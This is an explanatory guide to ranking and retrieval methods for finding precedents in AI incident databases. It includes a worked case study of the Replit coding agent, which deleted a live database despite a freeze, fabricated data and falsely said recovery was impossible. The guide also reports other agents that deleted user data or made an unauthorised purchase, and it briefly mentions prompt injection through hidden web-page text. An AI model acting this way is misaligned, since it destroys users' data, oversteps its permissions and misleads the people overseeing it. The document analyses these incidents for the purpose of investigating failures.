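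Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) can give credit for several right answers. Each one scores 1 / log₂(position + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. nDCG is the program's total score divided by the total for the best possible order. If the only right answer is in third place, nDCG is 0.5. Researchers can also give partly relevant results less credit.

If the analyst is instead looking for incidents with the same cause, the right answers might be the Serve crash and the glass door, which rank first and fourth. The total is then 1 + 0.43 = 1.43, the best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and nDCG is 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88.

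| Measure | Report linking | Search for the same cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy@1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy@3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 1 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The same list is mediocre for report linking but good for finding precedents. Conversely, a program that ranked the Coco record first and four irrelevant incidents after it would get a perfect score for report linking but find no precedents.

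### The AI Incident Database's similarity tool

The AIID has had a tool for comparing texts since 2022. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022), in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, describe how they built it as students at Oregon State University. It works in four steps:

1. Someone enters a text of at least 256 characters, not counting spaces, in the database's submission form.
2. The tool keeps the first 2,000 tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Almost every text in the database is shorter than this.
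3. Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, produces a list of numbers for each token. The tool uses only the list for a special token at the start, which acts as a summary of the whole text.
4. The tool calculates the cosine similarity between this list and a stored embedding for each incident, and displays the closest incidents.

An incident's stored embedding is the average of the embeddings of its reports. When an incident with three reports gains a fourth, the tool adds three quarters of the old average to one quarter of the new report's embedding, so it doesn't have to process the older reports again.

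Broce and colleagues tested the tool by leaving out one report at a time and checking whether the tool matched it to its own incident. It did so about 94% of the time. This test can't measure how well the tool handles incidents with only one report, because removing that report leaves nothing to match it to.

Broce and colleagues also noticed that incidents with few reports seemed less likely to get high similarity scores, though they wanted more research before drawing a conclusion. One possible reason is that averaging the embeddings of an incident's reports removes the peculiarities of individual articles. Suppose two reports on the same incident have the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), which average to (3.5, 3.5). A new report at (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 to either report alone but 1.00 to the average. The difference is small, but it could change the order of a list in which many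 incidents have similar scores. This matters to an analyst looking for precedents because an obscure incident with one good technical report may be more useful than a famous one with thirty news stories.

The tool's other known fault is that Longformer tends to represent a few sentences differently from a full article on the same subject, and Broce and colleagues warn that this can produce unintuitive results. An analyst who types a brief description of a new failure could run into this problem, so pasting in a complete article should work better.

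Editors originally used the tool to check whether a newly submitted event was already in the database. Broce and colleagues also planned to use it to fill a panel of similar incidents on each incident's page. Such a panel now exists, and a developer's copy of the bear repellent page labels the panel's suggestions "By textual similarity". It's unclear whether Longformer still produces them. In an article about grouping the companies and people in its records, the AI Incident Database acknowledges that text embeddings need better tuning for incident reports.

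Readers can flag unrelated suggestions, although the page has no explanation of what happens next. Editors can also add their own suggestions, as they did for the two Chicago crashes.

Under the current instructions, editors search by hand to decide whether an event is new. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to search incident summaries, names of companies and systems, locations, case names and distinctive phrases from the source. They instruct editors who are still unsure whether the event is in the database to keep the report and ask for a review instead of guessing.

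Atherton and McGregor also caution that a link between two incidents does not prove a common cause. They define a "similar incident" as only an informal observation that two events resemble each other, and editors may link incidents that share, for example, an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit. An analyst should treat every incident in the panel, including those that editors chose, as a suggestion to investigate.

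### How well programs link reports to incidents

Russo and colleagues ran the most detailed published test of text similarity on the AIID. They used an October 2024 copy of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and removed all the issues. They used 75% of the data for training, 12.5% for validation, and the remaining 475 reports for testing.

For each test report, a program had to rank the incidents, placing the incident to which editors had attached the report as high as possible. It compared the report's title and text with each incident's title and description. The 2022 tool instead compares a report with an average of other reports.

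Russo and colleagues tried four kinds of program. One was plain BM25. Another supplemented BM25 with artificial search queries written by a language model called T5. They also tested cross-encoders, which read a report and an incident together and judge how well they match, and embedding models, which process each text separately. The table gives the results for the best program of each kind:

| Program | Accuracy@3 | Accuracy@10 |
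|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.584 | 0.666 |
| BM25 with T5 | 0.704 | 0.790 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.666 | 0.837 |
| Embedding model | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Same embedding model, titles only | 0.772 | 0.855 |

The amount of text mattered much more than the choice of embedding model. All three models that Russo and colleagues tested had an Accuracy@3 of at least 0.974. Using titles alone reduced the best model's score from 0.982 to 0.772, which is unsurprising given headlines like the one about Amazon's safety record.

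Reports with descriptions shorter than the median did slightly better than those with longer ones, at 0.989 against 0.973. This is consistent with the 2022 tool's trouble with short texts, because a report shorter than the median can still be a complete news article. The test with titles alone is closer to an analyst typing a single line.

The gap between BM25 and the embedding models partly reflects training. Russo and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding models and cross-encoders on AIID data, which means they trained existing models further on reports and the incidents they belonged to. BM25 had no such training. Russo and colleagues give no results for embedding models without fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from comparing meanings and how much from training on this database.

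The 2022 tool used Longformer without fine-tuning, so its results give a hint of how much fine-tuning helps. Russo and colleagues don't report how often their best model ranked the right incident first, but its MRR@3 of 0.963 implies that it did so between 94% and 95% of the time, almost the same as the 94% that Broce and colleagues found. Fine-tuning may therefore have added less than the table suggests. The comparison is rough, since the database held only about 1,600 reports in 2022 and the older tool probably had fewer incidents to choose from.

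### Why the test may have been too easy

Russo and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the reports on an incident in the same set, but it seems that they didn't. The test set is almost exactly 12.5% of the 3,805 reports, which would be 475.6. If they had divided the data by incident, the size of the test set would have depended on how many reports each incident had, and would probably not have been so close to 12.5%.

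If the researchers divided the data by report, many incidents had reports in both the training and test sets. Of the 17 reports on the bear repellent accident, a random split would on average put about 13 in the training set and two in the test set. The model could learn during training that articles about Amazon and bear repellent belong to incident 2, and then be marked correct for recognising another such article. Such a test matches real use when a well-known event attracts more coverage, but it is poor evidence of how the model would handle new incidents, which it won't have seen in training.

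But this overlap probably isn't the main reason for the high scores. Russo and colleagues also trained a model on only the earliest 571 training reports. Many of the later incidents in the test set would have had no reports among these, yet the model still reached an Accuracy@3 of 0.921.

They then repeated the training with more and more of the later reports, always using the same test set:

| Training reports | Accuracy@3 | Accuracy@10 |
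|---|---|---|
| 571 | 0.921 | 0.975 |
| 1,142 | 0.940 | 0.990 |
| 1,713 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| 2,284 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| 2,855 | 0.953 | 0.975 |

Accuracy fell sharply at the third step, when the model got about 27 more test reports wrong than at the second, although Russo and colleagues describe the results as a consistent improvement. Accuracy@10 was the same at the end as at the beginning. The paper gives only one result for each step and doesn't explain the drop. If the drop was due to chance in training, chance could also explain the smaller overall rise in Accuracy@3, from 0.921 to 0.953.

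The last row is also puzzling because its 2,855 reports appear to make up the entire training set, yet the model scored 0.953 instead of the 0.982 in the main experiment. The difference is larger than the main result's stated margin of ±0.006. Russo and colleagues don't explain it, so 0.95 may be a safer estimate than 0.98.

New incidents are a more serious problem. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list, but in practice the first report on each incident has no correct match. With 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, this applies to about one report in five. A ranking program always returns a top result, so it needs a rule for rejecting weak matches, such as a minimum similarity score, but Russo and colleagues don't test one.

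These first reports may also have made the test easier. Editors write an incident's title and description from the sources they have at the time. If the split was random, around 100 of the 475 test reports were the first on their incident. The program had to match these reports with descriptions that editors may have based on them. A later article with different information would be harder to match.

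The tool could still be useful to an editor. Even at 95%, a list of three candidates would usually contain the right incident if the database had it, and the editor could check all three in a few minutes. Russo and colleagues propose trying it with editors at work as a next step.

### Why similar text can hide a different cause

The names, places and dates that help link reports can push the wrong incidents to the top in a precedent search. If an analyst searches with an article about the bear repellent accident, another accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey could outrank one in which a machine at a food factory crushed an aerosol can, even if only the factory accident had the same cause.

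Bear repellent had caused accidents at Amazon before. Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first* describes a can that reportedly ruptured at an Indiana warehouse earlier in 2018, and a similar accident in Haslet, Texas, in 2015 that reportedly involved a robot. An employee in Indiana called the product "a clamshell that pops open when you pick it up", apparently referring to its packaging. If the employee's description is accurate, an investigator in New Jersey should examine the packaging as well as the machine.

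The Volkswagen and security robot incidents that the database automatically suggests offer no such lead. The better precedents were already in the database, though, because the Fox Business article that mentions them is one of the reports attached to incident 2. A program that ranks incidents can't return an accident that has no record of its own, so an analyst should read the reports on the closest matches and look for mentions of earlier failures.

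Russo and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity may miss causal mechanisms and system features that a report doesn't explicitly describe. This is a serious limitation for AI incidents because journalists often don't know the cause. An embedding only reflects the text, so if neither of two articles mentions that a sensor failed, comparing their embeddings can't directly show that the two failures had this in common.

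The arrest in incident 72, for example, resembles the school case near Baltimore where a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun. In both cases, no human check stopped the police from acting on a machine's mistake. But a text search starting from the arrest would probably rank articles about Facebook, translation or the Israeli police highly. It might place reports on face recognition at Israeli checkpoints well above the school case, although those reports involve a different technology and document no misidentification.

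Fine-tuning for report linking could make this worse, because it usually trains a model to place a report close to its own incident and further from all the others. A model that learned to do this perfectly would place a report on the Coco crash far from the record of the Serve crash, because editors filed the crashes as separate incidents. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, since Russo and colleagues only scored matches to the same incident.

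An analyst can try to reduce the influence of names and places by rewriting the search. For the Coco crash, the analyst could replace the pasted article with a few paragraphs about a small delivery robot that drove into a transparent wall at walking pace, leaving out the company, city and date. This would only partly solve the problem, because the records would still contain their own names and places. A program can also rewrite both the search and the records before comparing them, for example as statements of what each system was meant to do. The AI Incident Database describes this approach in its case study on matching incidents to use cases.

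## Searching by purpose and combining several rankings

Searching for the name of the company or product involved is the quickest way to look for precedents. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls this the most obvious approach and the least reliable.

If a model has many uses, the search returns too many unrelated incidents. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page links Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to an incident in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 targets. It also links the company to an agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop, and to another that reportedly sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about a homicide. Someone investigating a customer service chatbot built on Claude would learn little from these incidents.

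The same search also misses incidents in which another company's system did the same job. Kornilova and colleagues give the example of a code-completion tool that produced unlicensed code. Such an incident is relevant to anyone whose software suggests code while a programmer types.

Product names work better for ordinary security flaws, because a flaw in a program's code is present wherever the program is installed. Many AI failures depend instead on how the system is used. Kornilova and colleagues point out that a language model that invents a citation is producing plausible text, as its developers built it to do. The harm comes when someone relies on it for accurate references.

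### Rewriting incidents as statements of purpose

Matching by purpose is difficult because incident reports describe what went wrong and often barely mention what the system was for. A company's internal documents do describe the purpose, but surround it with details about data handling, controls and reviews. GMF's goal labels would help, but Kornilova and colleagues found them slow to produce.

The method in their case study uses a language model instead:

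1. The model reads an incident and writes a plausible statement of the system's purpose, as someone could have written it before deployment.
2. For a system that a company uses or plans to use, the model reduces the company's own description to a similar statement.
3. An embedding model turns the statements into embeddings, and a program ranks the incidents by how close their statements are to the company's.

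For incident 72, the statement might be "Translate posts on a social network into the reader's language". This leaves out the arrest, the bulldozer and the company's name, so they can't affect the ranking.

The method was designed to warn system owners, but an analyst can also use it after a failure by writing a statement for the system that failed. The statements don't describe the failure, so if a translation feature mistranslates one post and leaks another, both incidents get nearly the same statement even though their causes may be unrelated. A purpose ranking can help the analyst decide where to look for an explanation, but comparing causes requires a second ranking.

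Some systems also have more than one purpose. Facebook offered translation to help people read each other's posts, but the police in effect used it to detect threats. A purpose statement written from the police's side would be much closer to the one for the school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. When the developer and the user had different purposes, it makes sense to write a statement for each and search twice. This may be impossible with general-purpose AI, because Kornilova and colleagues note that the purpose is sometimes known only to one user.

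They also warn that the language model may misrepresent the purpose. Hindsight is one possible cause, because the model has read about the failure before it writes the statement. If it described Facebook's feature as "Translate potentially threatening posts", the ranking would favour incidents about threats, even though nobody had threats in mind before deployment. An analyst can catch such errors by comparing the statements for the top results with the original reports.

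Trustible, an AI governance company, developed the method. It sponsors the AIID, and Kornilova is its director of machine learning. According to the case study, Trustible did not pay for the article. The case study includes no accuracy figures and no comparison with a search by vendor or by ordinary text, and it refers readers to Trustible's blog for technical details. The claim that purpose is the best basis for comparison is reasonable, but the case study doesn't test it.

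Some indirect evidence comes from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, which matches the Department of Energy's incident reports to documents about its projects so that old mistakes don't recur. The UChicago Data Science Clinic had the language model Llama 2 summarise the incident reports and compared six matching algorithms. Llama 2's summaries did little better than human-written ones, and using both together raised the similarity scores most. But higher scores don't necessarily mean better matches, because a summary could raise an incident's similarity to every project, including those where it's irrelevant.

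### Hypothetical Document Embeddings

Kornilova and colleagues compare Trustible's method to Hypothetical Document Embeddings (HyDE), a technique for searching a collection when nobody has examples of correct results to train on. A question and its answer often look quite different. "Why did the robot hit the shelter?" shares little with an engineer's note on how sensors respond to glass. HyDE therefore searches with an invented answer in place of the question. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, describe the steps:

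1. A language model receives the question, with an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question".
2. It writes *N* hypothetical documents, d₁ to d_N.
3. An embedding model *f* embeds these documents and the question *q*, and the program averages the results.
4. The program returns the real documents whose embeddings are closest to the average.

The embedding for the search is therefore:

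v = (f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)) / (N + 1)

The hypothetical documents can contain false details. A model asked about the Coco crash might write that rain had covered the robot's camera. Gao and colleagues expect the embedding to filter out such details, because it compresses a whole document into one list of numbers. Their experiments measured the quality of the results and did not check this directly. If the embedding kept the detail about rain, the search would rank incidents involving rain higher, and an analyst could mistake these for independent evidence that rain caused the crash.

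Averaging can also cause problems when the question is ambiguous, and an unexplained failure is ambiguous by nature. Gao and colleagues assume that the question has one clear meaning and leave ambiguous questions to later work. If one hypothetical document describes a sensor fault and another a brake fault, their average may be close to neither kind of incident, so an analyst with two rival explanations should run a separate search for each.

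On a set of web searches from 2019, HyDE scored 0.613 on nDCG@10, compared with 0.445 for the same embedding model using the question alone and 0.506 for BM25. Gao and colleagues also tested it on six smaller collections, including scientific claims and financial posts. HyDE beat the plain embedding model on all six and BM25 on five.

HyDE helped less when the embedding model had already been trained on examples of correct results. On the same web searches, one such model scored 0.621 alone, 0.674 with HyDE using the largest language model, and slightly below 0.621 with HyDE using either of two smaller ones. Russo and colleagues trained their embedding models on AIID reports, so rewriting the search might add little to them. But today's language models are much stronger than those of 2022 and may be less likely to make the results worse.

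These results don't apply directly to Trustible's method, because HyDE rewrites only the search query, while Trustible also rewrites the incident records. A mistake in a rewritten record affects every later search, whereas a bad hypothetical document from HyDE affects only one.

Another option is to search with real documents. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) uses feedback from language models to avoid the problems with hypothetical documents. In relevance feedback, a person or program marks the useful results of a first search, and a second search looks for more like them. An analyst can do this by hand by pasting the text of the best precedent so far into the search box.

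### Reciprocal rank fusion

An analyst may end up with three ranked lists, based on the full narrative, the system's purpose and the cause of the failure. Their scores aren't comparable. A BM25 score of 9.0 and a cosine similarity of 0.96 are on different scales, and adding them would let BM25 decide almost everything. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only each incident's position in each list:

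score = Σ 1 / (k + r)

Here *r* is the incident's rank in a list, and the sum runs over all the lists. The constant *k* is usually 60.

Suppose incident A has the narrative closest to the new failure but a different purpose and cause, while incident B is fairly close on all three:

| Incident | Narrative rank | Purpose rank | Cause rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 30 | 1/61 + 1/100 + 1/90 = 0.0375 |
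| B | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1/72 + 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0459 |

B ranks above A, even though A is first in one of the lists. With a constant of 60, first place adds only about 1.6 times as much to an incident's score as fortieth place, so an incident gains more from ranking well in several lists than from ranking first in one. With a constant of 0, first place would add 40 times as much as fortieth, and A would rank above B, with a score of 1.058 to B's 0.917.

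The analyst can also multiply each list's contribution by a weight. With a constant of 60, A would rank first here only if the narrative list's weight were more than four times that of each other list.

Missing information can distort the combined ranking. If the reports on B don't mention a cause, B is absent from the third list, its score falls to 0.0298, and A wins only because journalists knew less about B. Dividing each score by the number of lists that include the incident would put B back in front, 0.0149 to 0.0125. But an incident that came first in one list and was missing from the other two would then score 0.0164, more than B's average even with all three of its original ranks. It's safer to keep the simple sum and look separately at incidents with no stated cause.

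The three lists also overlap. A news report usually mentions what the system was for, so the narrative ranking already reflects the purpose to some extent, and the fused score partly counts it twice.

### A search for the Replit case

The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted his company's live database, despite a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that nobody could restore the database.

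To describe the failure, the analyst can use a full news report as the narrative and write short statements of purpose and cause for the other two searches. The purpose could be "Write and run code at a user's request to build and maintain an application". The cause could be "An agent with access to a live system took a destructive action that its user had forbidden, without asking for approval". The phrase "without asking for approval" has some support from Kumar and colleagues, who classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. The cause statement omits whether anything besides instructions enforced the freeze, because that is one of the things the analyst wants to find out.

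The agent's false claims about recovery need a separate statement because they came after the deletion. They can't have caused the deletion, but they may explain why the outage lasted so long.

**Removing duplicates.** The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the same event, as does record AIR-2025-0061 in AIR. An analyst who searched all three collections could mistake these for two perfectly matching precedents.

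In January 2026, searching by vendor found no other incidents, because the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page listed only this one. The record doesn't name the language model behind the agent, so the analyst can't search by the model's developer instead.

**Searching by goal.** This works much better. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page, together with the entries for individual incidents, gives several cases in which another company's coding agent destroyed data:

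- Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. The files it then moved overwrote one another until only one was left, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*.
- Google's Antigravity was supposed to clear a project's temporary files but deleted a user's entire D: drive, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) describes.
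- The coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* says the agent was working on a test environment but had an access token with broad powers.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol emptied a table in the engineer Bruno Lemos's live database while cleaning up after a test, because the address for the test database actually pointed to the live one.

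All four reports come from users or the press, and the companies may dispute the details. The same page lists a case in which a ransomware operator used Cursor to help break into companies. It matches by type of system, but a criminal directing an agent to attack others doesn't help explain why Replit's agent disobeyed its own user.

The database's text similarity panel finds none of these cases. For the Replit incident, it suggests a system that labelled Black people as gorillas, a security robot that ended up in a fountain, and YouTube's ban of a chess channel. The pages for Replit, Gemini CLI, Antigravity and PocketOS have twelve suggestions in total, and none involves a coding agent.

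All twelve are incidents from 2014 to 2020 with at least six reports each, while the four deletions have one to five. This fits Broce and colleagues' suspicion that incidents with few reports get lower scores, but it could also mean that the panel compares new incidents only with an older part of the database. The editors did better by hand, linking the Replit and Gemini CLI incidents to each other.

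An analyst searching by mechanism ignores what the system was for and looks for other agents that took a forbidden or unapproved action. One match is incident 1028, in which OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator reportedly made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 despite a safety protocol. The vendor, purpose and harm all differ from those in the Replit incident, but in both cases an agent acted when it should have waited for a person's approval.

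AIR's fields can narrow this kind of search. Of its 487 records, 38 describe a generative AI agent that caused a failure, or nearly did, with no attacker involved, and 17 of those agents were semi-autonomous. If Replit is one of them, as its description suggests, the analyst has 16 others to read. The registry can't help with permissions, however, because every record marks the agent's tool access as unknown. The PocketOS case suggests that tool access could be crucial.

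The table compares the most useful results, none of which involves Replit as the vendor:

| Incident | Date | Same goal? | Similar mechanism? | What to check at Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator purchase | Filed before Replit | No | Yes | Did any control require approval, and why didn't it work? |
| Gemini CLI | 21 July 2025 | Yes | Probably not | Did an earlier command fail without the agent noticing? |
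| Antigravity | 27 November 2025 | Yes | Probably not | Did the agent mean to delete something smaller? |
| PocketOS | 24 April 2026 | Yes | Possibly | Why could the agent's credentials delete live data? |
| Lemos's database | 13 July 2026 | Yes | Possibly | Did the agent think it was working on a test database? |

Of these five incidents, only the Operator purchase was available as a precedent when the Replit agent deleted the database, and a search limited to coding agents would have excluded it. Gemini CLI's failure came three days later. An analyst who reopens the Replit case now can still use the later incidents to work out what to ask, and all of them will be available as precedents the next time a coding agent deletes a database.

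Nobody has published purpose or cause rankings for these incidents, so the ranks below are invented to show how to combine the lists. The last column counts the cause list twice.

| Incident | Narrative rank | Purpose rank | Cause rank | Equal weights | Cause counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.0469 | 0.0621 |
| Lemos's database | 4 | 2 | 12 | 0.0456 | 0.0595 |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 3 | 35 | 0.0409 | 0.0514 |
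| Ransomware operator | 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.0313 | 0.0360 |
| Operator purchase | 70 | 90 | 3 | 0.0302 | 0.0461 |

With equal weights, the Operator purchase comes last, behind a ransomware case that doesn't help explain the failure. Fusion favors incidents that are similar in every way, so it tends to give a low rank to a precedent from a different field that shares only the cause. Counting the cause list twice moves the Operator purchase above the ransomware case, but an analyst who read only the top three would still miss it. The simplest remedy is to read the first few results of the cause list as well as those of the combined list.

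### Filters, weights and how much to read

A filter removes incidents that don't match, while a ranking only moves them down the list. Filters are best for facts that are nearly always available and that determine whether an incident belongs in the results. For example, the analyst can safely filter out a record of the same event because it is never a precedent. Filtering by goal is riskier, as the Operator purchase shows.

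Filtering by a field that is often empty is even worse. Kumar and colleagues found no information about safeguards in the sources for 390 of AIR's 487 records. A search restricted to incidents with a known safeguard failure would exclude at least four fifths of the registry, including many cases where a safeguard failed but nobody reported it. The analyst could instead use the field to rank matching records higher.

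The right weights depend on why someone is searching. A system owner who wants a warning should give more weight to the system's purpose. An analyst explaining a failure should give more weight to the cause if there is some evidence for it. If the stated cause is a guess, weighting it heavily mostly returns incidents that fit the guess.

There is no public collection of confirmed precedents for AI incidents that could be used to tune the weights, so equal weights are a reasonable start. The analyst can then change them to see which results move. In the illustration, PocketOS and the Lemos case stay in the top two places under both sets of weights. The Operator purchase moves, so whether the analyst reads it depends on a judgement about the weights, which the analyst should write down.

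Russo and colleagues' high scores for the first three results came from report linking, so they don't show how many precedents to read. One workable rule is to stop when further incidents no longer raise new questions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol also reportedly deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory, because one of its sub-agents got a folder's path wrong. This adds little for an analyst who has already read about the Antigravity incident, since both incidents lead to the same check, whether Replit's agent meant to delete something smaller. Reading the first five results from each of three lists means at most 15 incidents, and fewer if the lists overlap. If the purpose list keeps returning deletions of the wrong folder, the analyst would do better to read further down the cause list.

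## Checking whether a precedent's cause fits the new failure

A search like the one for the Replit case can leave an analyst with 15 incidents to read. Each resembles the new failure in some way, but the resemblance may have nothing to do with why the system failed, so the analyst has to test a precedent's explanation before applying it to the new failure.

### Surface and structural similarity

Two incidents have surface similarity if they share features a reader notices first, such as the product, the setting or the harm. They have structural similarity if the same causal relations produced the harm. The Replit deletion has surface similarity to the ransomware case because both involve a coding agent. It has structural similarity to Operator's unauthorised purchase because neither agent waited for approval.

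Psychologists have studied which kind of similarity brings an old case to mind. In the early 1980s, Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could use radiation to destroy an inoperable tumour when a beam strong enough to kill it would also kill the flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people find it unaided, and about 30% found it after reading a story about soldiers converging on a fort. When the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant, the figure rose to about 75%, so most people could use the story but didn't think to try it without a hint.

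*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) recounts these results and then separates the two kinds of similarity. In the first experiment, 30 students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read 18 new ones and wrote down any originals that came to mind. In one original, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

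Some students got a new story with similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in exchange for a promise and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with those feathers. Others got a story with the same plot but different characters, in which a country survives a badly aimed missile attack and sells the attacker its advanced computers, and the attacker promises peace.

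Stories with similar characters reminded students of the original 78% of the time, compared with 44% for stories with the same plot. But when the students then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could predict one story from the other, stories with similar characters scored 2.80 and stories with the same plot scored 4.40.

The instructions for the ratings had warned against superficial resemblances, which could have biased them. For the second experiment, Gentner and colleagues removed the warning and had 20 other people do the rating, while 36 students did the memory task. All the new stories included events like those in the originals, such as an attack, but differed in what else they shared:

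| Also shared with the original | Original came to mind | Rated soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and causal structure | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Causal structure only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Adding the same causal structure barely affected what people remembered, but it largely determined which matches they considered sound. In a third experiment, people recalled the original story 17% of the time when the new one shared only its characters, compared with 7% when the new one shared its causal structure. In a fourth, people could recognise the structural match when they had to choose between candidates, so they hadn't simply forgotten the plots.

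An analyst who says "this reminds me of the Amazon case" has probably noticed a surface match. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Reviving inert knowledge* that most such remindings are surface matches. Comparing full accounts of the two cases side by side is a better way to judge the match than trusting whichever case came to mind.

People can still misjudge a match. Gentner and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Reed in which people sometimes rated a mathematical problem that only looked similar as more useful than one with the same solution. They suggest that Reed's participants may have lacked the knowledge to apply the less obvious match. Someone checking a robot crash against a precedent needs to know how the robot's sensors work, or to ask someone who does.

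### Testing a precedent's cause

On 24 November 2022, a Tesla braked abruptly on San Francisco's Bay Bridge and set off an eight-car pileup that injured nine people. The driver told police that the car's "Full Self-Driving" software had malfunctioned, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 434*. An analyst who searches by label could retrieve the same database's *Incident 145*, in which a Tesla's software misidentified the moon as a yellow traffic light and kept slowing the car down.

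*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses this pair, taken from Paeth and colleagues, to warn that incidents with the same label can have different triggers. It describes both as accidents with similar harms, although the record for the moon incident mentions no crash. But it is right about the labels, since both records have the same machine-assigned ones from MIT's taxonomy. These attribute both incidents to a lack of capability or robustness in the AI, without any intent to cause harm.

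The analyst can check the match in five steps:

1. Rule out a duplicate. The incidents happened 16 months apart and only one was a pileup, so they are separate events. The analyst should also check that the explanation for one didn't come from the other.
2. Write the precedent's cause as a hypothesis about the new failure. "The software mistook the moon for a traffic light" is too specific, and the title of the pileup's record places it in a tunnel, where the moon wouldn't be visible. "The software malfunctioned" would fit almost anything. A useful version is "The software mistook a harmless object for a reason to stop".
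3. Write down at least one rival. The driver may have pressed the brake. Or the software may have slowed the car on purpose, for instance because it detected no hands on the wheel.
4. Work out what each hypothesis predicts, concentrating on observations that would be different if a rival were true.
5. Look for those observations, and record whether each one supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or is missing.

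For the pileup, the predictions would look roughly like this:

| Observation | Misread object | Deliberate slowing | Driver braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the car slowing abruptly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software in control at that moment | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Brake pedal pressed first | No | No | Yes |
| False detection logged just before | Yes | No | No |
| Warning to the driver logged just before | No | Yes | No |

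The public evidence mostly concerns the first two rows. Surveillance footage shows the car changing lanes and braking, but all three hypotheses predict this. Federal data show that driver-assistance software was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but not whether it was in control when the car braked. The California Highway Patrol couldn't confirm that it was and said Tesla would know, according to Entrepreneur's *Tesla Driver Says Full Self-Driving Mode Caused 8-Car Crash*.

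The moon explanation does not fit the pileup, because its trigger was absent. The car may still have misidentified some other object, which would give the two incidents a more general cause in common, but this has not been tested. Their shared label, "unexpected braking", is no evidence either way, because it describes what the car did and not why.

The moon incident has a much closer precedent. In June 2020, the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) recorded a car that stopped for a restaurant's sign. In both cases, the software reportedly mistook something harmless for a traffic signal and responded as it should to a real one. Neither record mentions an injury, so a search limited to collisions would miss both. The AI Incident Database's text similarity panel for the moon incident lists only crashes.

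Rival explanations are easiest to think of when they involve different kinds of cause. *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, divides the mechanisms behind incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) into intentional ones, such as misuse and cyberattacks, and unintentional ones, such as AI failures. If the precedent was an accident, the analyst could ask what the new incident would look like if someone had caused it deliberately.

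### The evidence an agent incident needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did, such as overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one incorrectly. "Cognitive" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think like people.

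An incident usually involves more than one group of factors. When hidden text on a web page causes an agent to leak data, the malicious page is a contextual factor and the scaffolding's failure to filter it is a system factor. A precedent could match the contextual factor but not the system factor, so the analyst should compare each group separately.

The paper also links the causes to the records that would reveal them:

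| Evidence | Examples | Mainly tests | Usually held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions | All three groups | Developer or deploying company |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, the exact model version, a way to rerun the system | System factors | Developer |
| Tool information | Permissions, error messages, the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors | Developer, deploying company or user |

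In the Replit case, an analyst who suspects that the agent's credentials caused the failure, as in the PocketOS incident, needs the tool information, which would show what the credentials permitted and who supplied them. If the analyst instead suspects a missing or failed approval control, as in the Operator incident, the scaffolding's logs could show whether the agent's command reached one. A news report that the agent "ignored instructions" fits both explanations.

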